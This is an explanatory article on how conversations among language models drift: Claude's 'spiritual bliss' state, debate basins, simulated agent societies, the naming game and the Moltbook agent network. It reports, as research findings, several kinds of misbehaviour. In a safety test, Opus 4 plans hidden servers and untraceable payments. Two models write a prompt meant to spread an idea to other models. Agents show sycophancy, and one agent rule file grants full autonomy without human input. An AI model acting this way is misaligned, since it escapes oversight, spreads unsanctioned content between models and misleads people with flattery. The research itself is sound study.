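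In 90–100% of conversations, the copies quickly began to discuss consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence. They were always warm and enthusiastic. Later they thanked each other profusely, and their messages became more poetic. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved to themes such as cosmic unity, and they often included Sanskrit words, emoji in place of sentences, or messages that were mostly empty space. In one example, the copies exchanged "Namaste" and then took turns describing the silence between them.

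| Word or emoji | Share of conversations containing it | Average uses per conversation | Most uses in one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "consciousness" | 100% | 95.7 | 553 |
| "eternal" | 99.5% | 53.8 | 342 |
| "love" | 95% | 52.8 | 411 |
| Praying hands | 42.5% | 13.1 | 136 |
| Spiral | 16.5% | 15.0 | 2,725 |

The share of conversations that contain a word or emoji is more informative than its average count per conversation, because a few conversations repeated one symbol many times. A single conversation contained about 91% of all the spiral emojis. Every conversation mentioned consciousness, but even the most common emoji appeared in only 65.5% of them, so the conversations were more alike in topic than in how they ended. In *Claude Finds God*, an Asterisk interview about these results, Kyle Fish, who set up the conversations, recalls that they all seemed to follow a very similar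 pattern.

The copies borrowed from Buddhism and other Eastern traditions but almost never mentioned supernatural beings. Spiritual bliss is therefore poor evidence that models share the human taste for minimally counterintuitive concepts. People can reason a lot about such a concept, for example a tree that listens, but can predict almost nothing from the idea that all consciousness is one. Spiritual bliss fits the other two predictions better, since it is extremely agreeable and begins with the models' own condition. But the models often remarked in their opening messages on the novelty of meeting another AI, so the setting suggested the topic.

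### Tasks, harmful requests and a way out

The 200 conversations all started from similar prompts, so they can't show whether Opus 4 drifts toward bliss from many different starting points. Anthropic's automated safety tests are better evidence because they gave the model specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. About 13% of the conversations in these tests reached the same state within 50 turns. In one, an auditor tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, and Opus 4 began by planning hidden servers and untraceable cryptocurrency payments. Midway through, it praised the beauty of the system that controlled it, and it ended with short lines about a "gateless gate" and a title of the Buddha.

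Reaching the same state from such different beginnings is good evidence of an attractor, and Anthropic observed no other comparable state in these tests. But the pull was slow or weak, since the other 87% of conversations didn't get there within 50 turns. The tests differed from the open conversations in both the task and the conversation partner, so we can't tell from the lower rate which difference kept Opus 4 from drifting.

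Anthropic saw a clearer effect when it let the copies end the conversation at any time. They stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they had usually not reached the spiritual or silent phase. The final phase therefore seems to depend partly on the experiment's requirement that the copies keep sending messages after the conversation had reached a natural end.

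Joyful talk of this kind was rare with people. Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations from early testing of Opus 4 and found 1,787 in which the model expressed extreme happiness. About 69 of those (3.87%) fell in a cluster about exploring consciousness. That count leaves out calmer discussions of the subject, but it suggests that human users rarely let a conversation develop the way it does between two copies of the model.

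### Other models end elsewhere

For its system card on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several Claude models. The prompts were variations on "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

| Model | Most common topic | Notable ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness and experience | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | How far the exchange is a performance (46%) | Swapping single emoji (57%) |
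| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Going in circles about why the conversation can't end (55%) |

Spiritual bliss disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. Opus 4.1 used an average of 1,306 emoji per conversation, compared with 0.2 for Opus 4.5 and 37 for Mythos Preview. The most common topic between copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was the conversation itself, which was the main subject in half of their conversations.

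Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations and fewer than 5% of Mythos Preview's, but the actual change in topic was smaller than that difference. Mythos Preview often opened by asking the other copy to describe its experience and give an unrehearsed answer. Anthropic classified the topic as uncertainty, though an outsider might reasonably call it consciousness. Mythos Preview's conversations still returned to the models' own experience, but without the mysticism of Sonnet 4's.

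It is less clear what the newest Claude models do. The tables of contents in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) and *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (September 2026) list no section on conversations between copies of the model.

In 30-turn conversations that began with open prompts much like Anthropic's, copies of GPT-5.2 tended to invent protocols, write rules and design software, and seldom turned to cosmic unity. When the prompt told them to talk about climbing, they began normally but eventually got stuck in a loop. When told not to design systems, they complied for a while but had produced a branching decision procedure by turn 22. Given both the climbing prompt and this instruction, they stayed on the subject but analysed climbing failures as engineers would. A climber who read the result thought it sounded like people who had read a lot about climbing but never done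 it.

The beginning of a conversation can also affect how it ends. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes earlier work by Bricknell, who found several distinct clusters of endings in DeepSeek-V3 and could predict the cluster from the opening conversation. A model may therefore have more than one attractor, like the Llama 3 models whose retellings gathered around two levels of positivity.

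A conversation between two different models can end in a way that seems typical of neither. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast invented a colour called "synchroil" that stood for mutual recognition between AIs. They wrote a five-clause covenant to honour it, performed a rite and composed a prompt meant to spread the idea to other models. Eventually Sonnet noted that they were probably stuck in a loop, and the conversation dwindled to silence. A single conversation can't show whether this pair would do the same again.

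### Do models have regions of their own?

Ko and Geiping studied such pairs more systematically by having models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. They instructed one participant to support a statement and the other to oppose it, and gave both the same kind of supporting arguments. They compared self-play, in which copies of one model debated each other, with mixed-play between different models.

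A program turned each reply into 384 numbers, so that replies with similar content and style got similar numbers. Ko and Geiping then subtracted the average for each topic, so the result should reflect how a model debates more than the topic. They treated the last reply as the endpoint of the conversation.

The researchers wanted to know whether each model's self-play endpoints formed a separate region, or basin. Their basin score for a model is a fraction:

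basin score = average squared distance to the nearest other model's endpoints / average squared distance of the model's own endpoints from their centre

Gemini Flash had the highest score, 4.08, and Nvidia's Nemotron the lowest, 1.50. Ko and Geiping take any score above 1 as a sign that a model has its own region. But the score can never be less than 1, because the distance in the numerator already includes the spread of the model's own endpoints. If two models each had two endpoints, at 0 and 2 on a line, the average squared distance between the two sets would be 2 and the spread within each would be 1. Both models would then score 2, even though their regions are identical. Four of the eight models scored less than 2.

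Other results are better evidence of separate regions. Plots of the debates show replies from different models starting close together and moving apart over the 20 turns. When Ko and Geiping repeated some of the debates three times, they ended in similar places. The models also separated when both participants had a neutral role, so the instructions to disagree didn't create the pattern. These are judgements from plots that reduce the 384 numbers to two, but they support the idea that the same model tends to end up debating in the same way on many topics.

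### Which model gives way?

Ko and Geiping measured influence by comparing where each model ended in self-play with where it ended in mixed-play. For example, model A might end at 0 when it debates itself, and model B at 100. If A ends at 30 and B at 90 when they debate each other, A has moved 30% of the way to B's usual endpoint, so its "partnerward pull" is 0.3, while B's is 0.1. B's dominance over A is the difference, 0.2. The gap between them has shrunk from 100 to 60, a contraction of 40%.

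Claude Haiku 4.5 moved the least, with an average pull of 0.27. Its dominance was 0.54 over Nemotron, 0.51 over GPT-4o mini and 0.48 over Gemini Flash, but only 0.04 over Qwen 3.5. GPT-4.1 nano moved the most, with a pull of 0.67. Ko and Geiping call it especially malleable, but their table pairs it only with GPT-4o mini, so its pull might be lower with other partners.

Random variation can also look like influence. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated points tend to be about equally far apart. If a model's usual endpoint, its partner's usual endpoint and its endpoint in the mixed debate were unrelated, they would form a roughly equilateral triangle. The formula would give a pull of 0.5 and a sideways movement of 0.87 times the distance between the two usual endpoints, even though the partner had no effect. The models' averages ranged from 0.27 to 0.67 for pull and from 0.73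 to 0.89 for sideways movement, so ordinary variation between debates could account for much of both. Differences in dominance are harder to explain this way, but a model whose replies vary more would look more malleable than it is.

Contraction is more convincing, because random variation alone wouldn't bring two models closer together. The average gap shrank by 23.6%. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano closed 68% of their gap, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart than usual. Some of the contraction may occur because two models in the same debate are usually discussing the same point by the last turn.

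The clearest evidence that the models influence each other comes from their habits. Another model scored every reply for eight traits on a scale from 0 to 1. In self-play, Haiku scored 0.33 for comments about the conversation itself, and the next highest model, Qwen 3.5, scored 0.12. Other models made more of these comments when paired with Haiku than in self-play, and no other partner produced as large an increase. GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and a lighter version of Gemini Flash likewise increased flattery in their partners.

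After each turn, the models rated their own position on the topic from 1 to 5, and these ratings didn't follow one pattern. In mixed debates, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to become more neutral whichever side they had to defend, and GPT models that had to oppose a statement sometimes became more supportive of it. Grok's ratings hardly changed. A model can therefore pick up its partner's way of talking without adopting its position, so similar language alone doesn't show that a belief has spread between models.

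### Small steps, agreement or character?

The writer Scott Alexander proposed in June 2025 that spiritual bliss is a small bias that compounds. In Ko and Geiping's summary of the argument, each model reflects its partner's positive tendencies back slightly more strongly. This would explain why the copies of Opus 4 usually hadn't reached the spiritual phase after seven turns, and why a test of single replies could miss the tendency, as with the invented texts that rarely turned mystical in one retelling.

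The accumulation of small biases explains how intense these conversations become better than it explains their topic. In Anthropic's examples, Opus 4 brought up the experience of being an AI in its first message, before anything could accumulate. Small biases also don't always grow. In Ko and Geiping's neutral discussions, each model's opinions settled at a characteristic level instead of becoming steadily more extreme.

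Researchers could test whether small changes accumulate into this drift by giving Opus 4 unfinished conversations that range from dry to ecstatic, then scoring whether its next message is more or less spiritual than the one before. If they do, its replies to dry conversations should be slightly more spiritual than the messages before them. Long conversations should settle at the level where its replies stop becoming more spiritual.

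Another possible explanation is models' tendency to agree with and flatter the other speaker, which researchers generally attribute to training on human ratings. When both speakers have this tendency, neither is likely to object to what the other says, especially to claims about their inner experience, which neither can check.

Models can end up agreeing even when instructed to disagree. In self-play debates where one copy was supposed to oppose the other, Nemotron scored 0.84 for agreement and only 0.03 for rebuttal. Grok, with the same instructions, scored 0.12 for agreement, so conversations between models don't inevitably end in mutual praise.

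The requirement to keep replying probably adds to the effect. After two models have agreed and thanked each other, they have little left to write except more thanks, a symbol or a blank message. This fits what happened when Opus 4 could leave, and Mythos Preview's long discussions of why it couldn't finish. But agreement alone doesn't determine what they talk about. Two agreeable models could praise each other's software designs as easily as each other's consciousness, and copies of GPT-5.2 do spend their time on designs.

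The character a model acquires in post-training could determine what it drifts toward discussing. Anthropic trains Claude to have selected traits, although it reports that spiritual bliss emerged without intentional training. The strongest support comes from Haiku 4.5, which tended to talk about the conversation itself in two very different experiments. It made the conversation its main topic when Anthropic's prompts left it free to choose, and it commented on the conversation more than any other model when Ko and Geiping told it to debate public policy. Because this habit appeared in both settings, it probably comes from the model and not from either prompt.

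Anthropic leaves open whether such tendencies amount to personalities or are only trained habits of style. Long conversations might also weaken a model's trained character instead of expressing it. Ko and Geiping cite Lu and colleagues (2026), who identified a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to the assistant character. Models drifted along it in long conversations, especially those that involved reflection on the models themselves. If the trained character does weaken, mystical language might come from the wider range of human writing that a model learned before post-training. A base model has no assistant character to lose, so comparing its conversations with those of its post-trained version would help distinguish the two possibilities.

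### What should change in a new generation?

If small biases accumulate over a conversation, a slight change in training could completely change how it ends, so two generations of a model might give nearly identical single replies and still diverge over 30 turns. If agreement and forced continuation mainly cause the drift, the topic could change from one generation to the next, but conversations should keep ending in repetition until developers make models less agreeable or experimenters let them end the conversation. If learned character matters most, both topics and endings should change whenever a developer changes its post-training, and models from different companies should differ even when their abilities are similar.

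The Claude results fit a combination of agreement and learned character. Conversations remained repetitive as the repeated content changed from cosmic affirmations to single emoji and then to circular talk about how to finish, but the mystical content disappeared within one generation. This suggests that the situation makes conversations repetitive and that training determines what the models repeat, although no one has tested the two separately in Claude. Accumulation is harder to assess because Anthropic's results describe whole conversations, not how much each reply adds to the last.

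Comparing generations can't show which part of training is responsible, because a new model usually differs from its predecessor in many ways. Later models may also have learned from articles about spiritual bliss, which have been public since 2025. The behaviour could have disappeared because Anthropic discouraged it, or as a side effect of other changes.

Comparing stages of training within a single model is cleaner. Conversations between copies of OLMo 3, the model whose public training data helped trace the stories about lighthouses, ended differently at different stages. Early in post-training, the copies repeated the same words or paragraphs. Early in the final stage, which used reinforcement learning, they discussed physics, gene editing and the glowing vampire squid. After 2,300 steps of that stage, four of five conversations ended in sparse, Zen-like language. Five conversations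 are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a serene ending can appear during post-training in a model that Anthropic didn't build.

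## Which ideas and conventions spread in simulated societies of agents?

Conversations between two models show what those models drift toward, but not how an idea spreads through a group. Researchers study this by building simulated societies in which dozens or hundreds of agents meet, talk and remember. In the best-known simulations, agents passed on local news and talked about a religion, but people had introduced both beforehand. Populations of agents have also developed conventions with less help, settling on a shared letter that nobody chose for them. They favoured some letters over others even when agents with no memory of the game showed no clear preference.

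### A party and an election in Smallville

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes Smallville, an early and influential simulated society set in a village in a simple video game. Its 25 inhabitants all ran on GPT-3.5. Each began with a one-paragraph description of its job and relationships, and the simulation covered two days of village life.

Each agent's memory was a list, in ordinary sentences, of what it had seen, done and heard. The list soon grew too long for the context window, so a program scored the entries and passed only the highest-scoring ones to the model. An entry scored higher if the agent had used it recently, if it was relevant to the current situation and if the model had rated it as important. On a ten-point scale of importance, the model gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush on a date. The recency score fell by 0.5% per hour of village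 time, so an entry last used a day earlier kept about 89% of its recency score.

This scoring builds a content bias into the agents' memory. If two events are equally recent and relevant, the more emotional one is more likely to reach the model and come up in conversation. In Smallville, the scoring code was enough to give emotional stories an advantage, though people may favour them for other reasons.

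The program also had the model write reflections whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The model wrote three questions about the latest 100 entries in the agent's memory list, then used the relevant entries to draw general conclusions, such as that a student was dedicated to his research. The program added these conclusions to the list, and later reflections could draw on them. The model outlined each day in five to eight parts, then divided these into steps of five to 15 minutes. An agent could abandon its plan when it met someone.

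Park and colleagues gave one agent, Sam Moore, a plan to run for mayor and another, Isabella Rodriguez, a plan to hold a Valentine's Day party at a café. At first, no other agent knew about either plan. After two days, eight agents knew about the candidacy and 13 about the party, counting Sam and Isabella. The researchers checked the agents' memories and found the conversation in which each had heard the news. Five of the 12 agents invited to the party came. Of the other seven, three had conflicting commitments and four expressed interest but never made plans to go.

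News of the party may have spread further because Isabella had a reason to tell everyone who came into the café. The comparison also rests on one party and one election in a single run, so it doesn't show that agents prefer parties to politics.

Some agents also added details to what they knew. Isabella claimed that Sam would make an announcement the next day, although the two had never discussed one. Another agent described a neighbour named Adam Smith as the author of *The Wealth of Nations*. Mistakes like the one about Smith could create an attractor, because other agents running on the same model would be likely to make them too.

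The agents' reluctance to turn down suggestions may have helped ideas spread. Other agents suggested adding a Shakespeare reading and a networking event to the party, and Isabella rarely refused, although neither matched the interests in her description. She later said she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that training to follow instructions made the agents too cooperative.

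### Twenty priests in Minecraft

In *Project Sid*, Ahn, Becker and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Altera studied religion in a much larger society. They placed 500 agents in the video game Minecraft for two and a half hours. About 200 started in six towns and the rest in the countryside. A language model generated their personalities, except for those of 20 priests in the town of Meadowbrook. The priests followed Pastafarianism, a parody religion whose god is the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Their instructions described them as passionate believers who couldn't help inviting others and were good at linking the faith to other people's interests.

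The researchers tracked the religion by searching the agents' speech for keywords. They counted an agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a direct convert, and one that said only "pasta" or "spaghetti" as an indirect convert. Both groups were still growing after two hours. The area within earshot of converts also grew as converts and priests travelled to other towns.

This method probably exaggerates the number of conversions. An agent that said "I don't want to join your Pastafarian church" would count as a direct convert. Agents could also move up the scale but not down, so the totals couldn't have fallen even if every convert had lost interest. The agents carried diamonds and other valuables, so a stricter test could have counted what they gave up for the church.

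The Flying Spaghetti Monster is counterintuitive because food doesn't normally have a mind, but the experiment can't show whether this helped the religion spread. To find out, the researchers could have told 20 equally determined agents to promote something ordinary, such as a gardening club.

Other topics became popular without priests to spread them. A language model summarised the agents' goals into 13 themes, which the researchers called memes and tracked by keyword. Environmental projects were popular in Woodhaven and pranks in Clearwater, and interest in each theme rose and fell at different times. Agents in the countryside produced fewer memes each than agents in towns, which the researchers attributed to having fewer social contacts.

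The list also included dance parties, talent shows, volunteering, meditation circles and vintage fashion. One entry came from a fault that left agents fixated on crafting with oak logs. Apart from the planted religion, no theme involved a supernatural being. Most of the themes were cheerful community activities, which fits the prediction that post-training makes shared content more agreeable. But the model that summarised the goals may have made them sound more wholesome than they were.

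The differences between towns may not result from agents influencing one another. Agents' memories described Woodhaven as a village in a forest, which alone could prompt talk about the environment. Each town also began with only about 33 agents, so a few with mischievous personalities could explain the pranks in Clearwater. The researchers analysed a single run. Repeating it with the personalities shuffled and the town names swapped would help separate these explanations.

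A smaller experiment in *Project Sid* compared what agents said with what they did. A law required 25 agents to put 20% of their goods into a community chest, and three others campaigned for higher or lower taxes. The campaigners changed the agents' opinions and votes. In one run, a vote cut the tax to between 5% and 10%, and average payments fell from 20% to 9%. When the researchers froze the law so that votes had no effect, payments stayed about the same, so campaigners could change agents' opinions without changing how much they paid while the law remained in force.

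Neither the Smallville nor the Minecraft simulation shows a religion arising unprompted. Park and colleagues planted news, and Altera's researchers planted both a doctrine and the agents who preached it. The Altera team also acknowledges that models trained on human knowledge can't show how a society would invent institutions such as democracy from nothing. People may also have planted ideas on Moltbook, where they write many of the agents' instructions.

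### Stories passed around a network

Agents can also develop a shared story when nobody tells them to promote one. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (Perez, Léger and colleagues, 2024), a separate study from the telephone game, agents wrote stories and sent them to their neighbours, who used them to write new ones.

In a single chain of 50 agents, the story changed in bursts, staying the same for several steps between changes. It varied little between the 14th and 41st versions, and the word "magic" lasted for almost the whole chain. This may indicate an attractor, but one chain can't show whether other stories would develop into similar ones. The researchers measured similarity by comparing the words in each version, so a new plot in familiar vocabulary could look like little change.

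The stories within each group of ten agents became more alike over ten generations. This happened fastest when every agent could read every other agent's story, more slowly when the agents formed two cliques, and slowest when they formed a circle. The experiment included five runs for each type of network.

Mixing alone could have this effect, even if the model isn't biased toward any particular story. The researchers didn't check whether separate groups ended up with the same kind of story, which would have been a test for attraction.

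Agents told to repeat stories produced similar ones, while agents told to make them as different as possible produced much more varied ones. In groups where half the agents were told to be creative and half to be uncreative, the stories changed in much the same way as in fully creative groups. Perez and colleagues describe all these findings as preliminary.

### Texts that make models repeat them

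Some texts persist because a model's natural reply to them is nearly the same text. In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues (2024) found such texts by repeatedly feeding a model its own last reply. They used three small models and stopped counting when the same text came back several times at regular intervals.

| Model | Size (billions of parameters) | Typical number of steps before the text repeated |
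|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 | 0.5 | 13 |
| TinyDolphin | 1.1 | 21 |
| Mistral | 7 | 191 |

In the published examples, Qwen and TinyDolphin started with random letters and numbers and ended up offering help. An offer of help reproduces easily, even without an instruction to copy it, because a polite assistant answers it with another offer. Mistral started with a question about whether AI would take over the world. By step 119, its output praised ethical collaboration and kept rewording the same few sentences.

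Stenzel and colleagues also created a "soup", a small collection of texts that several models rewrote. At each step, a randomly chosen model responded to one text, with one or more others as context, and its reply replaced that text. One soup began with passages from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in several languages. The texts were soon all in English, because one of the models, TinyDolphin, replied in English whatever the language of the text. Hundreds of messages later, the texts were about a mistake in the code for a web page.

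The model with the weakest language skills thus determined the group's language. The ending is harder to interpret, because it comes from one selected example and a stray piece of code may have started it. The offers of help are better evidence of attraction, because two different models arrived at them after starting from random text. But both models were tiny by current standards, and Mistral's much longer run suggests that larger models take longer to start repeating themselves exactly.

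### How agents agree on a letter

An offer of help or a story about magic can spread because of how a model responds to its content. A convention is useful only if others follow it. For example, driving on the left is no better than driving on the right until other drivers have chosen a side.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli used the naming game to study conventions in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). A program repeatedly picked two agents at random from a population of 24 copies of the same model. Each agent chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they differed.

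Each agent's prompt listed the letters and points from its last five rounds. It described a two-player game without mentioning a population, and agents got no reward for agreement across the whole group. The program shuffled the list of letters every time, so no letter could benefit from always coming first.

Every population settled on a single letter. Populations running on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by about the 15th round, while Llama 2 populations took longer. Agreement also emerged in populations of up to 200 agents.

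Populations settled on different letters in different runs, but they settled on some letters more often than others. This was partly because agents that could choose from the whole alphabet overwhelmingly picked A from the start, and the population followed. But some letters also became the convention more often even when agents showed no measurable preference in their first choice.

To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M and examined how Llama 3.1 agents responded to their first few rounds.

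| What the agent remembers | Chance of choosing M |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% |
| One round | 48.7% |
| Two rounds | 56.3% |

Neither of the first two figures differs significantly from 50%, but the last one does. Agents almost always repeated a letter that had just matched and switched after their first mismatch. After two mismatches, however, they favored M. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time, while an agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q only 45% of the time. This made M slightly more common, so agents had more successful rounds with M to remember, and its lead grew.

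The researchers call this a collective bias because it doesn't appear when they test an agent with an empty memory. The bias still comes from how individual agents respond, but their responses depend on what they remember. An evaluator could detect it by giving one agent pairs of invented histories that are identical except that the letters are swapped. Checking every history would be impractical because, with ten letters, one round has 100 possible outcomes and a five-round memory has ten billion.

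Instruction training doesn't seem to cause the bias. The base version of Llama 3.1 also developed a strong bias, even though the researchers had chosen two random strings that it initially picked about equally often.

### How many stubborn agents can overturn a convention?

Once a population had agreed on a letter, the researchers added agents that always played the other one and measured how many it took to make everyone else switch. Overturning a favoured letter took more of these committed agents than overturning a disfavoured one. The threshold also depended on the model, ranging from 2% of the population for Llama 3 to 67% for Llama 2.

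The Llama 3 populations had 48 agents, so 2% is one committed agent. These agents also remembered three rounds instead of five, which may have made them easier to convert, so the thresholds aren't strictly comparable. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the disfavoured letter without any committed agents.

*Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes a similar experiment with people, in which computer-controlled players made up between 15% and 35% of each of ten groups. Flint Ashery and colleagues put the human threshold at 25%. Thresholds for models vary too much to assume that this figure applies to agents.

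The committed agents won by changing which letter was likely to match, without making an argument or offering a more interesting letter. Someone can enjoy a ghost story and retell it in a town where nobody has heard it, but a private word is useless there. A convention can therefore last even if nobody likes it, then collapse once enough agents switch to another, whereas an appealing story can survive in one agent's notes until it reaches a new audience. The difference also matters for collusion, since competitors can profit from a shared convention whatever its content.

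In the naming game, Llama 3.1 populations that began in full agreement on Q moved to M, while those that began with M stayed there. M is therefore an attractor in the ordinary sense for these populations, although it has no meaning that could make it memorable.

### Did the models recognise the game?

The social scientists Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that models might know from their training data how such games are supposed to end. When they showed a model the prompt, it recognised a coordination game, advised repeating any successful choice and predicted rapid agreement. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models had misunderstood the situation. They asked several models five times each whether the game involved one opponent or a whole population, and the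 models always said one opponent.

If each pair of agents kept using the first letter that worked for them, as the model advised, different pairs would keep different letters and the population would never agree. Flint Ashery and colleagues add that agents following a script toward a fixed outcome wouldn't have given way to a committed minority.

A short calculation supports the reply. Suppose agents always repeat a letter that matched and otherwise adopt their partner's letter. Two agents that disagree then swap letters, so the number of agents using each letter never changes. Agents therefore had to break this rule to reach agreement, as they did after two mismatches, and recognising the game wouldn't tell them which letter to favour then.

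The objection is stronger against the broader idea that agents coordinate spontaneously. The prompt includes points for matching, and the models evidently treat matching as the goal. Only the agreement across the whole population and the preference for particular letters emerged without instruction.

### When the instructions produce the result

Instructions can also tell agents to behave in the way an experiment is meant to discover. *The PIMMUR Principles* audited 576 simulations from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. It checked whether the agents had distinct profiles, interacted, kept memories and were unaware of the experiment's purpose. It also checked whether the instructions avoided steering the agents and whether anyone had compared the results with data on real people. Of the simulations, 91.1% failed at least one of these checks.

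Six recent models rated about half of the instructions as steering agents too much, and they correctly identified an experiment's purpose 65.2% of the time. The ratings of steering are rough, because the models' agreement with human coders ranged from only 0.24 to 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The auditors reran five experiments to see how much such flaws mattered. In one about fake news, the original instructions told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. Removing that sentence cut the share of agents who believed the news from 56% to 33%. In another, about how social networks grow, the main pattern remained after the auditors' changes, so flawed instructions don't always invalidate a result.

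The auditors also reran a telephone game in which a chain of 15 agents passed on a message. They tested the original request for accuracy, a neutral prompt, and a request for inaccuracy. For each, they scored how much of the message's meaning survived, then compared the rates of loss.

| Comparison | Estimated difference | Probability of a difference this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and neutral instructions | 0.011 | Less than 0.01% |
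| Neutral and inaccurate instructions | 0.044 | 7.9% |

Messages lost their meaning faster without the request for accuracy, so the apparent fidelity of the original chains came partly from the prompt. The auditors also report no statistically significant difference between neutral and deliberately inaccurate chains, but this estimate is too imprecise to show that the two behave alike. If both estimates use the same scale, it is four times as large as the effect of removing the request for accuracy, which is almost certainly not due to chance. It is also much less precise than that effect. Its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.005 to 0.093, so neutral chains might be as unfaithful as deliberately inaccurate ones, or much more faithful.

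The audit also criticises the telephone game that supplied the measure of attractor strength, because the models in the game didn't have to remember the text. This matters little for studying how models change text, and the audit exempts studies concerned only with how groups of machines behave.

Agents' instructions still limit what such studies can show about machines. The Minecraft experiment is a reasonable test of how far 20 determined missionaries can spread a doctrine, but not of whether agents would take up religion by themselves. Testing that would require societies with neutral instructions and no priests, and a record of where each supernatural idea first appeared. Researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with different models, personalities and place names.

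Hiding an experiment's purpose from agents may become harder as models improve. In the auditors' pilot review of 39 papers, older models recognised the purpose only 50.8% of the time. The auditors suggest using models trained solely on historical texts, such as Talkie-13B, because those texts should not describe experiments devised later. Training data that ended in 1950 would exclude the naming game and Pastafarianism but include many older religions, so a faith that appeared among the agents could be a revival of something in that data.

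## What spread on Moltbook, and how much of it began with agents?

Moltbook, a social network for agents, opened in late January 2026 and gave researchers a far larger population to study than any simulated society. Within days, agents were posting about their own consciousness, a crustacean religion and the end of humanity. No experimenter had planted these ideas, but the agents' owners wrote many of their instructions and could tell them what to post. People probably started some of the best-known themes, although the main attempt to trace their origins relies on a weak measure. Agents had little detectable effect on one another's later posts, and much of what looked like spread could have come from shared instructions.

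### How an agent takes part

Moltbook resembles the discussion site Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in topic communities called submolts, while people are only supposed to watch. The agents typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent active on its owner's computer.

An agent's owner installs Moltbook as a "skill", a text file with instructions for a particular kind of task. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that following these instructions adds Moltbook to the agent's "heartbeat", a timer that wakes it at regular intervals. When it wakes, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it. It reads the feed and may comment on a post or write its own. The interval was about four hours at first, and Moltbook cut it to 30 minutes on 5 February.

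Each agent also has a persona file, SOUL.md. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), people use this file and others to set an agent's beliefs, tone and topics. Even an agent's independence can come from its instructions. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes a rule file that grants an agent "FULL autonomy", with an instruction not to wait for human input. An agent can therefore write every word of a post about a belief that its owner chose.

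People could also prompt an agent to post immediately, or post without using the agent at all. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that a security flaw let people post as any agent. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. Moltbook shut down temporarily on 31 January and reset the agents' login credentials.

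Moltbook stayed active after the first wave of publicity, but many early agents went quiet. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts up to 9 March. By then, 92.7% of the agents that had posted or commented at least five times had been silent for more than two days, though some may have come back later. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026; revised in October) covers more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Meta has since bought Moltbook.

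### A small religion with a lobster god

Crustafarianism first appeared on 29 January, in a post announcing that the Church of Molt was open and that "63 Prophet seats remain". The name is evidently a pun on Rastafarianism, as is Pastafarianism, which Altera's priests preached in Minecraft. The post's author, whether a person or a model, had a well-known joke to build on.

According to *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), the religion teaches that consciousness is a kind of molting, the process in which a crustacean sheds its shell to grow. It has a lobster god called Lorb and five tenets that serve as its sacred text. It also offers the hope that an agent's memory will survive death through backups of SOUL.md.

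The religion was much smaller than its publicity suggested. In nine days of data covering 27,269 agents and 137,485 posts, Zhang and colleagues found that its community had 51 subscribers, about 0.2% of the agents, and 153 posts, about 0.1% of the total. It was the most notable of 50 religious communities.

Li searched the whole site for keywords and found a higher share, 0.51% before the shutdown and 0.18% after it. But the keywords included "prophet" and "the claw", which also match posts about other religions or about CLAW, a cryptocurrency token that agents promoted heavily.

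### Are its beliefs counterintuitive?

Barrett's scheme gives a concept one point for each basic expectation it breaks. These beliefs score differently depending on whether coders take them literally. The coding below is an illustration, not the result of a study with independent coders.

| Belief | Literal reading | Score | Metaphorical reading | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorb is a lobster god | An animal with a human-like mind | 1 | A mascot for the site | 0 |
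| The Claw reached out from the depths to its followers | A body part that acts with a purpose | 1 | The OpenClaw program starting an agent | 0 |
| Consciousness is molting | A program that grows like an animal | 1 | An agent changing between sessions | 0 |
| Memory survives in backups of SOUL.md | A mind that returns after death | 1 | Someone restoring a saved file | 0 |

The counterintuitiveness score for molting depends on what molts. A lobster that sheds its shell scores zero because lobsters normally do this. A person who shed a shell would be strange but not counterintuitive, since many animals shed their outer covering. Only a program that molted would score a point, because people don't expect artefacts to grow.

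The belief about backups raises a similar problem. It would be counterintuitive for a dead person to return from a file, but programs do this every day. Barrett's coders always choose the simplest reading, so this belief should score zero, and molting probably should too. That leaves Lorb and perhaps the Claw, each with a single violation. They fit Boyer's prediction, but this is weak evidence for it because any cartoon lobster would fit too.

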